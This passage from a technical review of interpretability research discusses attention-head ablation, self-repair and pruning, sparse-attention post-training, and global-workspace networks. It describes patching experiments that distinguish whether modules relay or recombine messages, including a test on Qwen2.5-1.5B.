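These measurements cover only what a head adds directly to the output. A hub in the middle layers would affect the output mostly through the many components that read from it. We can't infer from self-repair among late heads whether those components could get the same information elsewhere. A head with no measurable effect may have a backup, or it may do nothing.

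### Heads that seem useless

Researchers were removing heads, mostly to make models smaller, long before they looked for hubs. Kadem and Zheng describe two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most of them hardly mattered. Heads with the strongest attention weren't necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch that the model could learn to turn off, with a penalty for leaving it on. Both studies found that models could lose most of their heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

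Something similar holds for much newer models. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Sok and colleagues in which removing heads with strong attention sinks from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models had a negligible effect on MMLU accuracy. This makes sense if heads that attend mostly to the sink are already inactive. But the removal might have caused damage that MMLU doesn't detect, since the super-weight results show that another multiple-choice test can miss damage.

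A head may also be inactive on the test texts but active on others. Li measured this for the induction heads in GPT-2. On ordinary text, three of them gave 79–97% of their attention to the first token, so they looked like good candidates for removal. On repeated random sequences, induction heads gave 84–93% of their attention to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Pruning them based on ordinary text would remove the heads the model needs to continue a repeated sequence.

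Schallon argues that some idle heads result from a design flaw rather than spare capacity. In four BLOOM models, 31–44% of heads attended mostly to the first token. The affected heads fell in a regular band, which Schallon attributes to ALiBi, the method these models use to represent distance between tokens. He gave the affected heads in one model new random weights and retrained them while freezing the rest of the model. The number of heads, out of 384, that didn't depend on the first token rose from 242 to 379.

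Retraining on web pages improved the model's predictions on other web pages, where perplexity fell from 32.4 to 29.3, but worsened them on a varied set of prompts, where it rose from 21.5 to 29.6. The gain could come from practice with that type of text. Still, the experiment shows that a head can be idle in a trained model and still be capable of other behavior. Ablation can miss this capability because it measures what a head currently contributes on the test texts.

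### Removing 99.6% of the connections

A different approach is to train the model to use fewer connections, instead of removing parts from a finished model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. They added a gate $G_{i,j}$ to every connection between two token positions in every head:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j G_{i,j}\, A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

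Each gate is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). In ordinary attention, every earlier position gets some weight, so a head always copies a little from all of them. A closed gate completely stops the copying between two positions. The model computes the probability that a gate is open from those two positions' vectors, so the open connections change with the text.

Training then minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit. The pressure to close gates increased whenever the loss was under the limit. The researchers also trained the new model to match the original's outputs.

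| Model | Loss before | Limit | Loss after | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

In OLMo, this leaves each head with one or two connections per token on average. The paper describes the original loss as preserved, which is nearly true. OLMo's loss rose by 0.047 nats, which raises perplexity by about 5%, and its benchmark scores remained comparable.

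Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of connections that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on several simple tasks. The sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals, but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads in the main comparison. On one prompt that required copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9.

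The figure of "up to 100 times" therefore refers to connections, not components. A connection is a single head copying from one position to another, so a model could use very few connections and still spread them over hundreds of heads. The reduction in heads is better evidence for a small set of components, and that reduction is modest.

One exception is also evidence against a fixed hub. For a task in which GPT-2 had to complete a year with a later one, the researchers ranked heads by their importance over the whole task instead of for each sentence. The sparse model then needed more heads than the original. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples of the same task. If so, each example relies on its own small set of heads rather than one shared by all of them.

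### Whether the sparse routes were there already

The open question is whether this training revealed routes that the original model was already using or created new ones.

Some of the evidence suggests that the routes already existed in the original model. Training started from the original weights, and the sparse model behaves much like the original. The heads that remained in the copying circuit also look like induction heads, which researchers had already found in ordinary models. Many of the closed connections probably carried very little. A head that is switched off in an ordinary model still has to attend to a sink, but a head with gates can close all of them. Closing a connection to a sink would lower the connection count without removing useful information.

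But the training was long, at 400,000 steps for OLMo and 1.2 million for GPT-2, and it rewarded the model for moving work onto fewer connections. Draye and colleagues describe the model as reorganising its connectivity. A model can match the original's outputs without matching its internal computation. In a small demonstration, they trained two models to add two-digit numbers, only one of them under pressure to use few connections. Both got the right answers, but the sparse model used a few clear connections while the other spread information over all the positions. Both models were trained from scratch, so they show only that very different internal computations can produce the same behaviour.

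The measured circuits probably reflect a mixture of both. To separate them, researchers could take the connections that the sparse model keeps on a given text, delete all the others in the original model, and test it without further training. If it still worked, those routes must already have existed in the original model. Researchers would have to replace each deleted connection with its average contribution, because removing connections to a sink might also remove a constant that the original model relies on.

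The contexts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Finding a fact among tens of thousands of tokens may require many more connections, and Draye and colleagues list long-range tasks as still to be tested.

### Checks for both errors

Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average at the same token position, detects when the component supplies only a constant. Patching in the component's output from another text then tests whether the model's answer follows that text's content. The control also has to match the size of the change, so for a component that writes very large vectors, a fair control disturbs the residual stream by the same amount in random directions.

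If a component seems not to matter, researchers can hold all later heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that those heads can't compensate. In the invented example with Mary and John, the score would then fall by the full 3.0 instead of 1.0. The 3.0 drop measures what the name movers contribute. In normal use the model would lose only 1.0 without them, because the later heads respond, so both numbers are worth reporting. The tests must also use measures other than multiple-choice accuracy and include texts on which the component is active.

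Backups are the hardest to rule out, because researchers have to remove them together with the component, usually without knowing which heads they are. A large model has too many combinations of heads to test them all, so researchers first need other evidence of which heads may back each other up, such as OV circuits that copy the same content.

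## Networks built with a shared workspace

Researchers who alter one component of an ordinary language model can't rule out that other components deliver the same information. Some have avoided this problem by building small networks whose modules communicate through a shared channel. The channel is a hub by design, but the modules usually learn during training what to send through it and how to use what they receive.

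### Slots, routers and lesions

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, gave a set of specialist modules a few shared memory slots. At each step, the modules compete to write to the slots, and then every module reads them. Both operations use attention. Leaving out some details, the writing step is

$$M \leftarrow \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

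Each row of $M$ is one slot. The queries $Q$ come from the slots' current contents, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the modules. The length of a key is $d$. The better a module's key matches a slot's query, the more that module contributes to the slot's new content. In a stricter version, only the few best-matching modules can write. When modules read from the slots, the modules supply the queries and the slots supply the keys and values.

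In one experiment, the network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls. The researchers added a workspace to an existing modular network and varied the number of slots. The separation score in the table measures how well the network represents each ball separately, where 1 is perfect.

| Slots | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
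| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the decline in performance with more slots as support for a limited-capacity channel. But two slots were worse than no workspace, so a channel can also be too narrow. The benefit was much smaller on a task that involved tracking a hidden object in videos, where the workspace raised a transformer's accuracy from 70.8% to 71.3%. These scores don't show what information the slots carry or how a module uses it.

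In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a network with a workspace that adds numbers by counting. One module reads a digit, an increment module adds one to the workspace's contents, and a third outputs the answer. A router, itself a small recurrent network, learns which module to connect at each step. To add 3 to 2, the router must load the "2", use the increment module three times and then connect the output module. The network answered every sum correctly when the digits were given as simple codes, and 90.0% correctly when they were given as images of handwritten digits. When sums required numbers of increments that were left out of training, it did better than a transformer and an older type of recurrent network in all but one comparison.

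In the version with simple codes, the researchers wrote the increment module by hand, so what it does with the message is known. This is harder to determine when the modules learn how to use the channel themselves.

The usual test is to remove the workspace. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, ran this test on agents that moved around a small grid, saw two cues and had to report both later. With all four slots, the agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes. With two slots they did so in 28.1%, and with none they never did.

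The zero follows from the architecture, because the cues could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. The two-slot result could have been more informative, but the agents had trained with four slots, so removing two may have caused some of the drop regardless of what they contained.

Phua also found that these agents were fragile. Adding noise to the slots at 4% of the signal's size lowered the accuracy of their reports from 100% to 75%. Phua attributes this drop to the workspace broadcasting noise along with content. But a second family of agents, with the same workspace and an extra module for monitoring their own state, stayed above 80% accuracy with noise at 50%. They remained robust even when the extra module was off and their actions depended directly on the workspace, so broadcasting alone can't explain the first agents' fragility.

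### A channel that is necessary but only relays

Suppose one module stores who has each object and another stores people's locations. Together they can compute where the football is, but not after a researcher cuts the channel between them. The first module may have sent the holder's name, which the second looked up in its own memory, and that would be recombination. Or the first module may have obtained the location in some other way and sent that, and the second only relayed it. Cutting the channel stops both processes, so the failure doesn't show which one occurred.

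He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed tests to tell these cases apart. They tried them on AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with only 6.9 million parameters that they built for the purpose.

AFGW answers questions about worlds with four objects, four people and four places. Each world comes as a list of records, such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". Some questions need only one record, but composition questions, such as where the football is, need both the record of who holds the object and the record of where that person is.

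The model has four modules, each with a private state that it updates as it works. One module can read only the records of who holds what, and another can read only the records of where people are. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. For every token of its answer, AFGW goes through four rounds of the same steps:

1. Every module receives the current broadcast.
2. The two reading modules form queries from the broadcast, their private state and the question, and use them to look up records in their own memory.
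3. Every module updates its private state and writes a packet, a vector of 640 numbers.
4. The network mixes the packets into the next broadcast.

The mixture is a weighted sum:

$$b^{r+1} = \sum_e \pi_e^r\, p_e^r$$

Here $p_e^r$ is the packet that module $e$ writes in round $r$, and $\pi_e^r$ is its weight. The network learns the weights, which add up to 1 across the four modules and an empty option. The empty option lets the network send a weak message or none.

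The module that produces the answer is the *receiver*. For the football question, the receiver has information about where people are, and another module, the *source*, has information about who holds the football. The output depends on the receiver's final state and its last lookup, and it has no direct access to the workspace. He and Wu fixed which records each module reads and which module answers each type of question. Training rewarded only correct answers, so the model had to learn what to put in the packets and how to use them.

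Capacity is hardly a constraint in this design, because a packet can hold two whole word vectors and there are only four people to name.

### Three answers to one question

In the central test, a form of patching, the researchers run AFGW on one world (the recipient) and replace one of the source's packets with the packet the same source wrote in another world (the donor).

In the recipient world, Jeff has the football. He is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor world, Bill has the football, and he is in the kitchen. After the transplant, the answer to "Where is the football?" depends on what the receiver does with the packet:

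| What the receiver does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the packet | Room |
| Relays the donor world's answer | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own record of where Bill is | Hospital |

The third answer is wrong in both worlds and can arise only if the holder comes from the donor and the location from the recipient.

An ordinary patch usually can't distinguish relay from recombination. The donor world normally differs only in who holds the football, so Bill is in the hospital in both worlds, and relay and recombination both give "hospital". To avoid this, He and Wu used only pairs of worlds in which all three answers differ. They chose the pairs from the facts alone, without looking at the model's outputs.

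The test was first checked on four small networks whose computation was known. Two could only relay an answer from the source, and two could only combine the source's message with the receiver's own records. The transplant identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

### The four tests

With the workspace on, the four main versions of AFGW correctly answered 98% of composition questions in tests on new worlds. Setting every broadcast to zero lowered that accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that need only one record fell by at most 2.3 points.

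The models then got 21–27% of composition questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The best possible guesser with access to the receiver's records would have scored 46–53%, because those records narrow down the answer. The models therefore came to depend on the workspace more than the design required.

Zeroing the broadcast could have done the damage by removing a constant that the modules rely on. He and Wu checked this in four more models with the same design but less training, which answered 65–79% of the questions. Replacing the broadcast with an average, or with one from an unrelated world, did about as much harm as zeroing it, so the models must depend on the part of the broadcast that varies with the input.

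**Transplanting a message.** The researchers transplanted the source's packet from the third round, the last one that can affect the receiver's final lookup. The models gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0% and the original answer in 0.7%. As a control, the researchers transplanted the fourth-round packet, which no module reads, and no answer changed.

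The packet's contents fit this result. Part of each packet consists of word vectors from the records the module has just read. Transplanting only that part produced the recombined answer in 1,741 cases, while transplanting only the rest did so in 41, so the source seems mostly to send a name.

**Changing the receiver's queries.** The name could affect the answer in two ways. It could change which record the receiver looks up, or it could enter the receiver's private state and change the answer from there. To separate the two, the researchers recorded the receiver's final queries with and without the transplant. They then combined each set of queries with each broadcast and measured how often the model gave the recombined answer:

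| | Original queries | Queries caused by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Broadcast with the transplanted packet | 0.4% | 97.2% |

The answer changed with the queries. Restoring the original queries brought back the original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, although the transplanted message was still in the broadcast. Installing the new queries without the message gave the same answer as the full transplant, also in 2,047 cases. Random query changes of the same size left most of the transplant's effect in place.

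The queries also specify a particular person. In a second donor world, a third person, Cara, had the football. Installing the queries caused by the packet from that world made the models report Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with two cases without an intervention.

To test sending one message to several receivers, He and Wu trained two models with one source and three receivers. The receivers held different facts about people (their locations, colours and access rights), so the same name should lead each one to a different answer. Transplanting a single packet made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the transplant.

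The intact models got all three answers right only 85% of the time, so 84% is close to the highest possible result. This is rare direct evidence that several receivers use the same message and that each combines it with different knowledge. But the models were designed to have these receivers, and there were only three.

### Whether competition matters

AFGW also worked without the competition for access that workspace theory describes. With all the weights fixed at one fifth, the models answered as accurately as before. Transplanting the source's packets from the first three rounds produced the recombined answer in 2,001 of 2,048 cases, the same number as with learned weights. The main difference was that transplanting a single packet produced 1,835 recombined answers instead of 1,990, so learned weights seem to concentrate the message in one packet.

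These questions are a weak test of competition, though. Only one module has the missing fact, so two useful messages rarely compete.

A version with shared slots, modelled on the design of Goyal and colleagues, spread the message out even more. In two such models, intervening on one packet produced the recombined answer in 235 and 213 of 512 cases, and intervening on three did so in 432 and 416. The three-packet figures almost exactly match how often the models answer such questions correctly without an intervention. Testing only one packet would therefore have underestimated the message's effect by about half. These models also answered questions about small worlds, so it remains unknown what the modules in the bouncing-ball network do with their slots.

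### A broadcast that the modules don't use

A trained network can also not use its broadcast. He and Wu built a similar model in which one module could read all the records and the output could read the workspace directly. The model had to follow short stories about people moving around and picking things up. Two such models correctly answered all 8,192 test questions, half of which were compositions.

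The researchers checked 2,048 answers, and none changed when they zeroed the broadcast to the modules or replaced it with one from a run on a different question. The module with the records did all the lookups itself, so it didn't need information from the other modules.

Zeroing the workspace for both the modules and the output made the models lose about a quarter of their answers. Most of that loss came from the output, which read from the workspace. The modules weren't communicating through it, but this ablation alone would have made it look like a moderately important communication channel.

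### A model that learned to relay

In AFGW, the source has no access to people's locations, so it can't compute the answer and relay it. Letting the source read both kinds of record made relay possible, but the models still recombined. They also recombined when the receiver could read both kinds and didn't need the workspace. Those models still lost 75 percentage points on composition questions when the workspace was off.

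A change in the training data produced relay. The researchers trained two versions of a model whose source could read everything. In one, they scrambled the receiver's own records on every composition question during training, so only the source could find the answer. In the other, the receiver's records stayed intact. Both versions had intact records in the tests, each of which used 512 questions:

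| Result | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 45 | 121 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Relayed answer after the three-answer transplant | 511 | 0 |
| Recombined answer after the three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

The two models look like the same kind of system by the first three measures, but their modules divide the work in opposite ways. Changing one module's records during the test confirmed this. The first model's answers followed the source's records, while the second's followed the receiver's.

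Scrambling the receiver's records on only a quarter of the composition questions was enough to make all four trained models relay in most cases. This is a warning for studies of larger models, whose training data could have similar unplanned effects. Showing that a component is necessary, or even that patching it changes the answer, does not show that any later component computes with what it sends.

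### When there is a second route

In the experiments described so far, the workspace was the only link between the modules. An ordinary transformer has many links, and when researchers remove a component, self-repair can hide what that component contributed. To imitate this, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two reading modules of AFGW. They also switched the workspace off on half of the training examples, so the models had to learn to work without it.

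The two resulting models answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly. Different interventions gave very different impressions of how much they used the workspace:

| Intervention on the workspace | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero: correct answers lost | 22 | 6 |
| Replaced with the broadcast from another world: correct answers lost | 96 | 84 |
| Packet transplanted: answers changed to the recombined one | 76 | 134 |
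| Packet altered by random noise of the same size: answers changed to the recombined one | 3 | 2 |

The transplant shows that the models use the workspace when it is working. Zero ablation tests only whether they can do without it, and they mostly can, because they learned during training to cope with a broadcast of zeros. A realistic but wrong broadcast does much more harm than an empty one, because nothing about it would lead the models to ignore it.

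The second route also carried some of the information, since transplanting its messages changed 171 and 123 answers to the recombined answer. Restoring the receiver's original queries undid nearly all of these changes too, because both routes act through the same final lookup. The query test can therefore show where a receiver uses a message, but not which route delivered it.

The models used the second route only because training had forced them to. When that route's connections started at zero and the workspace was always on, the models left the route almost unused.

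### A test in Qwen

He and Wu also tried the transplant and the query test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, using a task in which they knew where the message would be. The model first answered a question about who owned something by giving a name. The next prompt contained a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person just named. The model could answer by looking back at the name it had written and finding it in the table.

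The researchers replaced the name's representation at layer 4 with the one from a run with a different owner. That run's table had different codes, so relay and recombination again predicted different answers. Recombined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128, while copies of that run's code rose only from 5 to 11.

A transformer has no separate lookup module, so for the query test the researchers used the attention weights from the last position to each earlier position in layers 20 to 27. The transplant had changed 72 answers. In 70 of these cases, restoring the original attention weights brought back the original answer, and installing the new attention weights alone reproduced the changed one. Random changes of the same size passed both checks in only 2 cases.

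Qwen therefore seems to use the name much as AFGW does, to decide which entry to read. But when the researchers replaced the keys and values at the name's position with averages, Qwen still answered 69 questions correctly, down from 100, probably because it could work out the owner again from the earlier text.

This result supports the method more than it supports the existence of a hub, because neither intervention isolated a small set of components that delivered the message. The message was at a token position, which every head can read, and the query test changed attention across eight layers.

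### Using the tests where nobody knows the interface

In both AFGW and Qwen, the researchers knew where the message was and where the model would use it. In a large model that does many tasks, they would have to find both. Full versions of the tests need three things:

- a *carrier*, meaning an activation that contains the message and that researchers can replace;
- inputs for which ignoring, relaying and recombining the message give different answers;
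- a *receiver* whose way of reading the message researchers can change separately from the message itself.

The second requirement is often the easiest to meet, and some existing experiments could be redesigned to meet it. In the tests with national flags, the question was about the capital in both the run on the Canadian flag and the run that supplied the Australian values, so relay and recombination both predicted "Canberra". If the question in the Australian run had been about the currency code, relay would have predicted "AUD" and recombination would still have predicted "Canberra". If the Australian values had no effect, the model would have answered "Ottawa".

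Such a transplant could come first because researchers don't need to know which component receives the message. The model's final answer shows whether something later in the network combined the message with the question. He and Wu suggest studying workspace-like representations in large models next, and attention heads would be natural carriers to test because researchers can replace their outputs one at a time or together. To connect the result to a small set of components, researchers would transplant the outputs of the chosen heads and compare the effect with that of transplanting outputs from an equal number of random heads in the same layers.

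Finding the receivers is harder because a head's message has thousands of possible receivers. Path patching can test them one at a time, but it would miss cases where several receivers can replace each other. If a receiver is an attention head, researchers can then restore or install its attention weights, as in Qwen. An MLP layer has no attention weights to separate what it looks up from what it receives, so researchers would need a different version of the query test.
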